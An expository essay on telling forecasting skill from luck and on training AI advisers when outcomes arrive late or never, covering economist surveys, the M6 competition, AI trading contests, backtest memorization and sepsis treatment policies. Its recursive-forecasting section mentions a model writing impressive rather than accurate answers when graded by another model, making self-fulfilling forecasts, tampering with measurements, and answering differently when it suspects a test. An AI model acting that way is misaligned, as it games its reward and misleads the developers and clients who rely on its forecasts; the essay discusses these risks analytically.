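Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang's *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) examined three years of interest rate and inflation forecasts by economists in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey. It counted an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast, and measured how often each economist's forecast was also that far from the average when the outcome was extreme. According to Daily Speculations, a trading blog that criticized the study, the correlation between this measure and an economist's average error was 0.53, so economists who called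 more of the extremes tended to be less accurate overall. The economist with the most correct extreme calls, six, had the worst overall record. In *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), Denrell told the *Harvard Business Review* that that economist's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

Denrell illustrates a lucky call with Sung Won Sohn, who came closest in the last survey period by predicting high inflation when most others did not. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous survey periods.

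Denrell and Fang's explanation is that extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one. Forecasters who overreact to a single clue predict them often and are sometimes right. Suppose outcomes are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and two forecasters see a clue that equals the outcome plus a random error with the same standard deviation. The careful forecaster reports half the clue, which is the best forecast, and the overreacting one reports the whole clue. The table counts outcomes above 2 as extreme highs, which make up about 23 in every 1,000 outcomes.

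| Per 1,000 forecasts | Careful forecaster | Overreacting forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Predictions of an extreme high | 2.3 | 79 |
| Correct predictions of an extreme high | 1.4 | 14 |

If overreacting and careful forecasters are equally common, a correct extreme prediction is ten times as likely to come from an overreacting one. Their misses show that they are the worse forecasters, since only 18% of their extreme predictions come true, compared with about 60% for careful forecasters.

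Daily Speculations objects that the correlation is partly built into the measure, because anyone who often strays from the average will tend to have large errors. That is true of forecasters who stray without good reason, but forecasters with better information would have been right when they strayed, and the data could have shown this but did not. The blog's other objection, that three years is a short period, is harder to answer because all the economists faced the same few surprises, so their 55 records provide much less evidence than 55 independent ones would.

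Forecasters may also exaggerate because of incentives rather than poor judgement. Mitchell and Pearce examined interest-rate and exchange-rate forecasts from the same panel and found that independent forecasters made more radical predictions than those employed by financial institutions. This fits the theory of tournaments, in which forecasters exaggerate because they need to stand out. Denrell thinks the survey gave its economists no such incentive. The cause matters little to someone choosing an adviser, because both kinds of exaggeration produce some impressive hits but poor average accuracy.

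People make the same mistake when they review forecasts only after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) points out that always predicting disaster then becomes a worthwhile strategy, since nobody counts the false alarms.

Picking people by results can work if they are judged on their whole record. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise organizers with enough resources to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. According to a book review on the blog Slate Star Codex, about 70% of the "superforecasters" chosen after the first year of Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments kept that status in the second, and the correlation in accuracy between years was 0.65. With that correlation, a forecaster who finished two standard deviations above average one year would be expected to finish 1.3 above average the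 next, because about a third of the lead was luck.

### Forecasts and returns in the M6 competition

The M6 competition tested whether good forecasters also make good investors. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes how 163 teams competed over twelve four-week rounds, starting in March 2022. The assets were 50 American shares and 50 exchange-traded funds. In each round, teams gave the probability that each asset's return would fall in the bottom fifth of the 100, the next fifth and so on. They also submitted a portfolio, which could include bets on falling prices.

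The organizers graded forecasts and portfolios separately. For forecasts they used the ranked probability score, which resembles the Brier score but penalizes a forecast more when it is further from the correct fifth. Lower scores are better, and a forecast that gives every fifth a 20% chance scores 0.16. They scored each portfolio by dividing its return by the standard deviation of its daily returns.

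Only 38 teams beat the 20% forecast, and 47 beat a portfolio that held all 100 assets equally. Eleven did both, about the number expected if the two skills were unrelated (38 × 47 / 163). Across the 138 teams that submitted forecasts of their own, the correlation between the two scores was 0.04. It was 0.7 among the top fifth of teams by combined rank, but 0.12 among the top 5%, which is only about seven teams.

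The link is weak partly because a team could forecast well without knowing which prices would rise. A volatile share is more likely than a steady one to finish in the top fifth and also more likely to finish in the bottom fifth. A team that recognizes volatile shares will therefore get a good forecasting score but still won't know whether to buy or sell them. The team that won the combined prize reports in *Designing Time-Series Models With Hypernetworks & Adversarial Portfolios* (2024) that its forecasts, the fourth best in the competition, seemed to contain no useful information about average returns.

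That team, which finished sixth in investing, adjusted its portfolio according to its place on the leaderboard. Most competitors were betting on rising prices, so the team could overtake them by betting on falling prices if prices fell. After falling behind, it bet against all 100 assets in the eighth round, and the equal portfolio happened to lose 7.3%. The team then protected its position by matching most competitors and betting on rising prices again. Its simulations suggest that such a strategy can triple the chance of first place but has a negative expected return. The team estimates that it raised its own chance of a top-20 finish only from 12% to at most 19%, and it attributes its investing rank mostly to chance.

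The monthly results suggest that the forecasting scores reflected more skill than the investment scores did. Three teams beat the 20% forecast in all twelve rounds. If every team had an even chance in each round, the expected number of such teams would be 0.04. No team beat the equal portfolio in every round, and one did so in eleven. If the teams' results were independent, luck alone would produce at least one record that good about 40% of the time. Makridakis and colleagues consider one year too short to separate skill from luck in investing. A training reward based on M6 portfolios would therefore have been far noisier than one based on M6 forecasts, and would have favoured different teams.

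### Live trading contests between AI models

In October 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies in a 16-day contest called Alpha Arena. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists final balances ranging from $12,231 for Alibaba's Qwen3 Max to $4,126 for OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's model made 5%, and those from Anthropic, Google and xAI lost between 42% and 58%.

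Nof1 then ran four two-week contests in which eight models traded American technology shares. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models lost about a third of the capital overall, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). In a longer test by HKU Business School, ten models, each with $100,000, traded mainly currencies for six weeks from April 2026 (*Testing AI in the Real World*, 2026).

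| Contest | Models | Length | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season | 6 | 16 days | +22% (Qwen) | −59% (GPT-5) |
| Alpha Arena, later contests | 8 | Four contests of two weeks | 6 of 32 results profitable | About a third of all capital lost |
| HKU Business School | 10 | Six weeks | +9.9% (Qwen) | −15.1% (DeepSeek) |

The rankings held only in part. Qwen came first in both the first season and the Hong Kong test. If all ten models in Hong Kong were equally good, the earlier winner would have had a one in ten chance of winning again. DeepSeek fell from second place to last. GPT-5 came last in the first season, while a later GPT model roughly broke even in Hong Kong. xAI's Grok finished fifth of six in the first season, but a newer version had the best result in the later contest where models were told how their rivals were doing. Developers had released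 new versions between contests, and the markets were different, so a change in rank could reflect a better model, a more suitable market or luck.

For the same reason, the contests cannot show which training method produces a good trader, though they do show what a client would get by picking the latest winner. Qwen and GPT-5 differ in training text, size, rewards and risk-taking, and nobody ran two copies of one model that differed only in their training reward.

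The latest winner may also just be lucky, like the best of the 20 risky advisers in the earlier example. The blog Flat Circle followed 11 trading arenas. ThinkAdvisor reports that each had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. *When Agents Trade* (2025) concluded from its own live test that AI agents can trade profitably, but none of its agents was consistently best on every asset. One made 39.66% on the cryptocurrency ether in one configuration and lost money on bitcoin.

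The same model can get different results from the same market data. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) found that a model made dramatically different trades when it saw the same data again, even on the setting meant to remove randomness from its answers. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) replayed past markets and found that two runs of one model that differed only in the random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst of six models in the 2026 market were 8.7 points apart. If runs vary as much as in the replays, six equally good models with one run each would typically show a gap of almost 12 points between best and worst, so a contest that runs each model once could not have told these six apart.

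Wang also split each return into the part that came from choosing particular shares and the part that anyone would have earned by holding the same kinds of shares. The second part made up 78% of the return in the median run, and none of the 91 runs showed a statistically significant gain from the choice of shares. Rewarding these agents for raw profit would mostly have trained them to own more shares while prices rose.

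### How long a contest needs to run

Investors measure skill with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return above that of cash, divided by the standard deviation of yearly returns. After a number of years, the evidence for a positive Sharpe ratio, measured in standard errors, is about

Sharpe ratio × √years

*What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) calculates that a strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years to reach two standard errors. Even then, it will fall short half the time by chance.

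| True Sharpe ratio | Years until the expected result is two standard errors | Years for an 80% chance of reaching two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 11 | 22 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

By the same formula, a trader would need a Sharpe ratio of almost 10 to reach two standard errors in a 16-day contest, and about 6 in a six-week contest.

Comparing two traders takes longer if their results are independent, because both records contain luck. It can take less time if they hold similar assets, since market movements then affect both and cancel out. If their returns have the same volatility and a correlation of ρ, the number of years is

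2(1 − ρ) × (2 / difference in Sharpe ratios)²

For a difference of 0.6, this takes 22 years if the correlation is zero and about four and a half years if it is 0.8. Picking the best of ten traders takes even longer because of the optimizer's curse.

More frequent decisions make it easier to demonstrate skill if the decisions are independent. A firm that makes thousands of trades a day can demonstrate skill within months, according to *What survives honest evaluation?* But the 1,418 trades that Qwen made in one two-week Alpha Arena contest all took place in the same market, so they provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent trades.

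Forecasting contests can include many separate questions, but telling closely matched forecasters apart still takes a lot of them. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that reliably telling an AI agent from the market consensus would take 2,200 predictions if their average scores differed by 0.008, and 15,500 if they differed by 0.003. A random forecaster trails by about 0.14, which 50 rounds are enough to detect. In the Metaculus tournament, professionals beat the best AI systems by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, a statistically significant lead. In Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* the lead had shrunk to 0.26 points. Equally skilled groups would show a gap at least that large by luck about 94% of the time, so that season's results don't show which group is better.

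### Profits before and after the knowledge cutoff

Since live contests take so long, developers usually test trading programs on past prices (backtesting). An AI model may have memorized those prices from its training text, as forecasting models can memorize the answers to old questions. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 shares during two quarters of 2021 and two quarters of 2024. The market rose a little over 13% in each period.

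The agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period, and their Sharpe ratios 51% to 62% lower. So the agents kept 28% to 50% of their original returns, although the paper describes the profits as collapsing to "a statistical zero".

This comparison alone is weak evidence of memorization. A Sharpe ratio measured over half a year has a standard error of about 1.4, so the difference between two such ratios has a standard error of about 2. All five agents did worse, but they used the same model and traded the same shares in the same two periods, so they could have been unlucky together.

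More direct tests make memory a convincing explanation. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o and two other models 2,000 questions about past prices and market events, and average accuracy was above 85% on every type of question. When they altered the news, prices and indicators that the agents received, one agent, FinMem, kept 82% of its predictions. Wang asked a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any market data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The correlation between its guesses and the actual moves fell from 0.69 before its cutoff to 0.25 after it, which was not clearly different from zero.

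Training an adviser on outcomes it remembers can make it less accurate on unseen data. Li and colleagues trained two small models on financial data from 2020 to 2022. Accuracy on a period within those years rose from 52–55% to 72–77%, while accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth. A developer who relied on a backtest from the training years would have seen only the improvement.

News data can leak future information into a test even if the model has memorized none of it. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share for a day after good company news and bets against it after bad news. When the program matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. But 178 of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the rule was trading on them before they were published. When it could trade only at the next opening, it lost 0.067% per trade.

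Few researchers control for these problems. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (2026) examined 91 papers on AI trading, of which 75 included a trading test. Half of those tests deducted no trading costs, and only six papers tested their method in a live market.

### A treatment policy for sepsis

Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues trained a treatment policy for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on the recorded results of doctors' decisions (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, 2018). Doctors treat sepsis partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give.

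The researchers used the records of about 17,000 stays in American intensive care units. They divided each stay into four-hour steps and sorted the patients' conditions into 750 groups and the doses into 25 combinations. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. The program then estimated which doses led to the highest average reward in each group.

The researchers produced 500 candidate policies from different random divisions of the data, ranked them by the lower end of the confidence interval for each policy's value, and chose the highest. This guards against picking a policy whose estimate is high only because it is uncertain, but the best of 500 noisy estimates is still likely to be too high. They also checked the chosen policy on a second, larger set of hospital records, where mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses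 it recommended.

No patient in the records had actually been treated by the policy, so the researchers had to estimate its value from patients whose treatment resembled it. The usual method gives each patient the weight

product over all steps of (policy's probability of the dose given / doctors' probability of that dose)

If the policy recommends exactly one dose at each step, a patient's weight falls to zero once the doctor chooses a different one. Three days of treatment contain 18 steps. If doctors agreed with the policy 80% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps, only 0.8¹⁸, or 1.8%, of patients would match throughout, about 300 out of 17,000. If they agreed half the time, probably no patient would match.

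One of the main warnings in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Omer Gottesman and colleagues, 2019) is that a study with thousands of patients may base its estimate on a handful. Those few are also unlikely to be typical, since patients who had short stays or needed little treatment are the most likely to match the treatment policy being evaluated.

Their other main concern was that doctors act on information that the records leave out. If a doctor gives a high dose because a patient looks close to death, the data will link high doses to deaths even if the drug helped, and more records of the same kind would not remove this error. The same problem could also explain why patients did best when their doses matched the policy, because doctors may depart from ordinary doses mostly when a patient is getting worse.

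Paul Festor and colleagues (2022) defined four kinds of hazardous decision and found that the policy made three of them less often than doctors did, with no clear difference in the fourth. This is evidence about safety in those situations but not about survival. Zhiyao Luo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluations of treatment policies on a public sepsis dataset. The ranking of methods depended on the formula used to estimate their value, and policies that chose treatments at random sometimes scored better than trained ones.

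On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Randomized trials of fluid restriction avoid the problem of doctors' hidden reasons for choosing a treatment, because chance decides who gets which one. The American CLOVERS trial (2023) compared a similar but much simpler approach, less fluid and earlier vasopressors, with more generous use of fluid in 1,563 patients. Within 90 days, 14.0% of patients in the restricted-fluid group had died, compared with 14.9% in the other group. The European CLASSIC trial (2022) also restricted fluid, in 1,554 patients with septic shock. Mortality was 42.3% with restriction and 42.1% with standard care.

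Neither trial tested the policy's main intended advantage, which was fitting doses to each patient. Their results do make it less likely that giving every patient less fluid would save many lives. The margin of error in CLOVERS was about plus or minus 3.5 percentage points, so less fluid could still have a small benefit. A trial with similar mortality would need about 20,000 patients for a true difference of one percentage point to equal two standard errors.

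## Questions that resolve late or never

In the sepsis trials, doctors knew after 90 days which patients had survived. Many strategy questions have no set date when the result will be known, so a developer training an adviser on them needs a substitute for the result. The options depend on why the result is missing.

| Why there is no result to reward | Example | Possible substitutes |
|---|---|---|
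| It takes years | Will the new factory pay for itself? | Later market prices or later forecasts |
| The event is too rare | Will there be a nuclear war this century? | Related events that resolve sooner, other forecasters' answers, consistency checks |
| The question is vague | Did the reform strengthen the economy? | A later judgement by a model or by the client |
| Nobody tried the strategy | What would have happened if the board had approved the merger? | Other forecasters' answers |

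An outcome-blind rubric is also possible in all four cases.

If an outcome is only slow to arrive, the developer can eventually check the substitute measure against it. Waiting helps much less with rare events, since it takes over a thousand questions to tell a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%. In *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts*, Tereick recommends questions that resolve soon but bear on the distant event. For nuclear war, one might ask how many armed clashes will occur between nuclear powers. Such proxies can help evaluate forecasters, give them feedback and encourage them to gather information.

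Developers can sometimes make a vague question precise. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, cites a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, which anyone can compare with the actual figure. But replacing "strengthened the economy" with a growth rate changes the question, and an adviser trained on growth may neglect unemployment. Developers can also ask the client later. In *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, ivy0 describes training a model partly on personal questions such as "If I do X, will I regret it?" But regret depends on luck, so training on this label rewards some bad advice that happened to work.

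An untried strategy has no result to wait for. A developer can avoid this problem in future decisions by choosing some actions at random, but not in decisions people have already made.

### Later forecasts as labels

Lee and colleagues suggest scoring a forecast against a market price from a later date, when traders know more. One of their examples is a question from December about whether SpaceX will complete an orbital flight by June. Suppose a test in February has a 50% chance of going well. The flight then has an 80% chance of success if the test goes well and a 20% chance if it goes badly, so in December the chance is

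0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%

If traders judge the situation correctly, the price after the test will be 80% or 20%. Either price is 30 percentage points from the correct December forecast of 50%, while the final result, coded as 0% or 100%, is 50 points away. Both the price and the result average 50% over many similar cases. But averaging prices takes (30/50)², or 36%, as many cases as averaging results to reach the same precision, and the prices are available months earlier.

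The later price can also be a better label than the December price. Suppose traders in December always overestimate the chance of a good test at 70%. The December price is then 62%, 12 points above the correct 50%. The February price avoids this error because traders know the test result by then. After about seven comparable cases, the average February price is typically closer to 50% than the December price is.

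Other mistakes remain. If traders overestimate the flight's chances by 5 points whatever the test result, the February price contains the same error. Outcomes then become the better label after

(0.5² − 0.3²) / 0.05² = 64 comparable cases

In simulations by Lee and colleagues, later prices could beat both early prices and outcomes with a moderate number of cases, especially if traders had misjudged the intermediate event.

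Most strategic decisions have no market, so Lee and colleagues also consider using a model's own later forecast as a training label. A February forecast can help train one made in December because it can reflect two more months of news. This also works for vague questions, such as whether ChatGPT had a positive effect on English teaching. The researchers warn that the labels will be noisy if the later forecasts are poor. Consistent bias would be worse than noise, because a model that always favours educational technology would confirm its own optimistic forecasts.

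Training on price labels may also teach the model the wrong skill. ivy0 reports that training on prices from busy markets quickly improved forecasts on similar questions but generalized poorly to other kinds. ivy0 suggests that because busy markets attract a lot of online commentary, the model learns to look for somebody else's forecast instead of reasoning independently. That skill would not help a company with a confidential plan. However, ivy0 gives no figures for this comparison, and the explanation is a hypothesis.

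### Forecasting the next forecast

A chain of later forecasts can connect a distant question to its result. *Recursive forecasting* (Arun, 2026), a blog post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposes this for models that pursue only rewards they will receive soon. In its example, developers train a model called Requiem on real outcomes for questions that resolve within about a month. For questions that take longer to resolve, another model grades Requiem's answers immediately. Requiem therefore learns to forecast accurately up to a month ahead but to write impressive answers about later events, even if it could forecast those well too.

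In August, the developer wants a forecast of a November election, so it asks Requiem to predict its own next answer. On August 7, Requiem predicts what it will say on September 7. On September 7, it predicts what it will say on October 7, when it forecasts the election itself. The table gives numbers for this example, with squared error as the penalty.

| Date of forecast | Forecast | Compared with | Penalty |
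|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | 55% | September forecast of 60% | 0.0025 |
| September 7 | 60% | October forecast of 70% | 0.01 |
| October 7 | 70% | Candidate wins (100%) | 0.09 |

Each penalty arrives after one month. A forecast has the smallest expected squared error when it equals the average of what it will be compared with, so the best forecast in October is the candidate's true chance of winning. The best forecast in September is the average October forecast, which is the chance of winning given what is known in September. The same argument applies in August, so honest forecasts are optimal at every step.

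The method resembles temporal difference learning, an older form of reinforcement learning that adjusts each estimate toward the next one:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (next estimate − old estimate)

With a learning rate of 0.1, the August estimate would move from 55% to 55.5%. But Arun mainly wants to draw out an ability the model already has. The method might work even before training if the developer explains the rules. A commenter on *Higher order forecasts* suggested a similar chain for human forecasters, who have little reason to work on a question about 2050 if nobody will pay them until then.

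### How a bias adds up along the chain

Suppose the model also has a slight preference for high forecasts. Following a formula in one of Arun's footnotes, it chooses its forecast p to maximize the expected value of

−(p − next forecast)² + b × p

where b is the strength of the preference. The expression is largest when

p = expected next forecast + b/2

If the candidate's true chance is q, the October forecast will be q + b/2. The September forecast adds another b/2 to the expected October forecast, and the August forecast adds a third. In general,

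forecast n steps before the result = q + n × b/2

With b at 0.04, the August forecast is 6 points too high, while a direct forecast would be 2 points too high. In a chain of monthly forecasts about a five-year strategy, an initial chance of 50% would reach 100% after 25 steps. Longer steps would reduce the bias, but the model would have to optimize for more distant rewards.

Under the log score, the bias grows exponentially with the number of steps. For unlikely events, each step multiplies the forecast by about 1/(1 − b). If b is 0.1, ten steps raise a 1% forecast to nearly 3%.

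Arun expects training to correct such a bias, because every step produces a visible error, and the correction can be fairly quick. If forecasts typically change by 8 points in a month, a bias of 2 points equals two standard errors after (2 × 8 / 2)² = 64 independent forecasts. The last step is harder to correct because its label is an outcome. For events with a 70% chance, detecting the same bias would take about 2,100 outcomes. An error in the October forecast passes back to August in full, and comparing the forecasts with each other cannot reveal it.

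### Limits of the proposal

The chain of predictions has to end in an observed fact. Otherwise, as Arun points out, the model could make arbitrary predictions as long as they agreed with one another. The method therefore suits results that arrive late, but not the merger that the board rejected, whose result will never be known. The developer also has to keep control of the rewards and measurements until the chain ends. If other AI systems might take control of the rewards before then, the model could predict whatever those systems would reward.

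Another condition is that the forecasts do not substantially affect the result. Otherwise the model could gain by making self-fulfilling forecasts, as in the bank run example. Actions the model takes between forecasts could make this problem worse. Arun also advises against training another model to obtain favourable forecasts, because that model could learn to tamper with whatever the developer measures.

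The model must also expect the developer to follow through. If it predicts that the chain is only a test and its answer will be graded immediately, it again has a reason to write whatever looks good. The method also doesn't help if the model prioritizes pleasing the user over getting reward. Arun's post proposes the method but reports no experiments, so nobody yet knows how serious these problems would be in practice.

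### Scoring forecasters against one another

If there will never be a result, a developer can compare forecasters' answers with each other instead. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide accurate forecasters into two separate teams and reward each forecaster for predicting the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to do careful research, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same research.

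The researchers first tested the method on ten questions with real answers, such as what oil prices and Covid-19 case counts would be a few weeks later. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on actual results, and another for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters. The third group received prizes at random. The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations from the third group's average, so lower is better.

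| Basis of the prize | Median error |
|---|---|
| Actual results | −0.53 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Random draw | −0.34 |

Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as scoring on results. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each forecast, it did slightly but significantly worse. The participants had a good target, since the study's superforecasters were competing on actual results and had a median error of −0.87. But for a question about the next fifty years, perhaps nobody knows who would make a good panel.

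In the second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from Covid-19. The researchers asked what would happen if the government introduced each policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. Without that condition, a forecaster might have expected more deaths in a world with a mask mandate, because governments are more likely to impose one when many people are dying.

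The teams did not communicate, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 correlated at 0.83. Both teams could still be wrong. In August 2020, the forecasters' combined median for that year's deaths was 280,000, and the actual number was almost 379,000. If the other team's median was also 280,000, a forecaster scored against it would have earned a perfect score for saying 280,000 and a poor one for correctly saying 379,000.

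The forecasters' ranking of policies can be right even if the total is wrong, and later research partly supports it. The forecasters and a later European study both concluded that banning only large gatherings did relatively little. But the forecasters considered a strict three-week stay-at-home order the most effective single policy, while several later studies found weak evidence that such orders worked. Karger and colleagues think differences in how strict the orders were may explain part of the disagreement.

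Forecasters can also agree without doing any work. If three people win a prize for giving the same estimate of pandemic deaths in the next century, they can all say zero. Karger and colleagues argue that one participant who is known to work hard can prevent this, because the others then have to match a careful answer. Forecasters also gain nothing from a fact that the other team has missed. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But the best strategic ideas may be ones that hardly anyone else would have. Two copies of one AI model would agree especially easily, because they have the same blind spots.

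Economists have developed related methods for getting honest answers without knowing the truth. In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, people answer a question and also predict how others will answer. Part of the reward for an answer is

ln(actual share giving the answer / predicted share)

Suppose 30% of advisers say that a rejected merger would have succeeded, although the group predicted that only 20% would say so. Those advisers earn ln(0.3/0.2) = +0.41, and the rest earn ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13. The idea is that people who hold an opinion tend to expect more agreement than others do, so an honest answer is more likely to turn out surprisingly common. The method depends on assumptions about what people believe about one another, and it rewards only honesty. If all the advisers relied on the same false accounts, their honest answers would be wrong.

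### Checking whether forecasts fit together

Consistency checks need only one forecaster. If a model gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite a 50% chance, at least one forecast is wrong by 5 points or more. Someone could sell the model two bets, one on each outcome, that each pay $1 if they win. The model would buy them for 60 and 50 cents, and the seller would collect $1.10 and pay out exactly $1 whatever happened. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book.

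Lee and colleagues describe ten rules that Paleka and colleagues use to test language models. Besides the rule for opposites, the ten include that a forecast should stay the same when the question is paraphrased, and that an event should be rated at least as likely as anything that implies it. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applies such checks to share returns several years ahead, for which no results exist yet. For example, if share B has four possible outcomes, the probabilities of share A falling sharply alongside each one should add up to the probability that share A falls sharply.

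Correcting an inconsistency can improve forecasts. If a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, changing these to 55% and 45% lowers the total of their Brier scores by 0.005 whether or not the event happens. Looking at related questions may help more. The winner of one Metaculus contest for AI forecasters had its model consider additional outcomes, such as the economy first shrinking in the summer or winter when the question asked only about the autumn.

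But a model can satisfy every consistency rule and still be badly wrong. One that gives a nuclear war next year a 90% chance, and adjusts all its other forecasts to match, is consistent. Rewarding consistency alone could make forecasts worse. A model that correctly says 70% for an event but 35% for its opposite would become consistent if it changed the correct 70% to 65%.

### Long-range forecasts that have come due

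A few old studies show how well people forecast over decades. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked experts and other well-educated people which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers after the last questions resolved in 2022 and published the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

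| Subject | Experts' Brier score | Others' Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Experts on nuclear weapons forecast proliferation better than the others did, and not simply because they predicted it more often. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Experts on borders did no better than the others on border questions. Accuracy also fell faster with distance on those questions. The Brier score rose by about 0.005 per year for borders and 0.002 for nuclear weapons, or 0.10 and 0.04 over the 20 years between the shortest and longest forecasts.

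The evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Three countries changed their nuclear status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The main comparison covered 126 combinations of country, starting year and time span, but Pakistan's 1998 tests determined the outcomes of five of them. The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. The results show that some long-range skill is possible, but not that it extends to company strategy.

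The forecasters also tended to underestimate how risk accumulates. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period and the periods are independent, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. When forecasters gave a chance of at least 10% for the first five years, their forecasts for longer periods were usually lower than this formula implies. The nuclear experts' forecasts came closest to the formula.

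Forecasts of nuclear war show why rare events are hard to score. In 1997, the nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. No weapon was used, so the experts had better (lower) scores on the 10- and 25-year forecasts, 0.01 against 0.06. A single use in the first ten years would have reversed the ranking, giving the experts 0.85 and the others 0.73. For the next hundred years, the two groups gave almost the same chance, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had been more accurate would hardly change a client's estimate.

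### Near-term accuracy and views of the distant future

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked the same people about both the near and the distant future. It ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 9%.

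Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. The people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. The researchers think people may look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of being proved wrong soon. If so, good judgement on quick questions may partly depend on the prospect of feedback, and may weaken without it.

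By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the participants' accuracy on these with their estimates of risk by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so early accuracy was little help in deciding whose long-term estimates to trust.

This does not prove that short-term skill is useless for long-term questions, because nobody yet knows which estimates for 2100 are right. The test also had limited power. With 169 participants, a correlation has a margin of error of about 0.15, and luck in the 38 results would make any true correlation look smaller. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

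The choice of questions can also decide who looks better. On four tests of AI progress, experts gave the actual results an average chance of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. One of those results was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to which superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance. Judging the groups on AI alone would favour the experts, although the four results largely share a cause and the groups were about equally accurate overall. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

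The tournament also shows how hard it is to find good short-term proxies. On many of the near-term questions, the two groups gave similar forecasts despite their disagreement about 2100. If both groups give an event a 30% chance, whether it happens can't show which group is right about the distant future. If one group had said 40% and the other 20%, and the event happened, the odds in favour of the first group would double. A useful proxy therefore has to be a question on which people with different long-term views give different forecasts.

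### Whether skill on quick questions carries over to strategy

ivy0 expects forecasting practice to give a model a better understanding of how the world changes, and therefore to make it a better adviser on decisions of all sizes. In ivy0's experiments, a version of DeepSeek V3.1 learned to search archived web pages and forecast events that had already resolved. It then outperformed much larger models on 100 later questions from Metaculus. The most varied training set, which included the personal decisions, seemed to generalize best. This is encouraging, but 100 questions are few, and they typically asked about events only months away. The poor results of training on market prices also show that skill does not always carry over even from one kind of quick question to another.

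Sceptics of training on long projects point out that there are few completed plans to learn from, and that adding computing power does not make a five-year plan finish sooner. If good strategy depends on knowledge that only long projects provide, a model could become excellent at monthly forecasts without gaining that knowledge.

One reply is that general abilities might be enough for an AI model to succeed without training on similar tasks, as they have been for people. People flew to the moon without having trained on earlier moon landings, and founders of very successful companies usually haven't practised on dozens of similar companies. In that case, a developer could promise the model a reward if its business succeeds, and wait.

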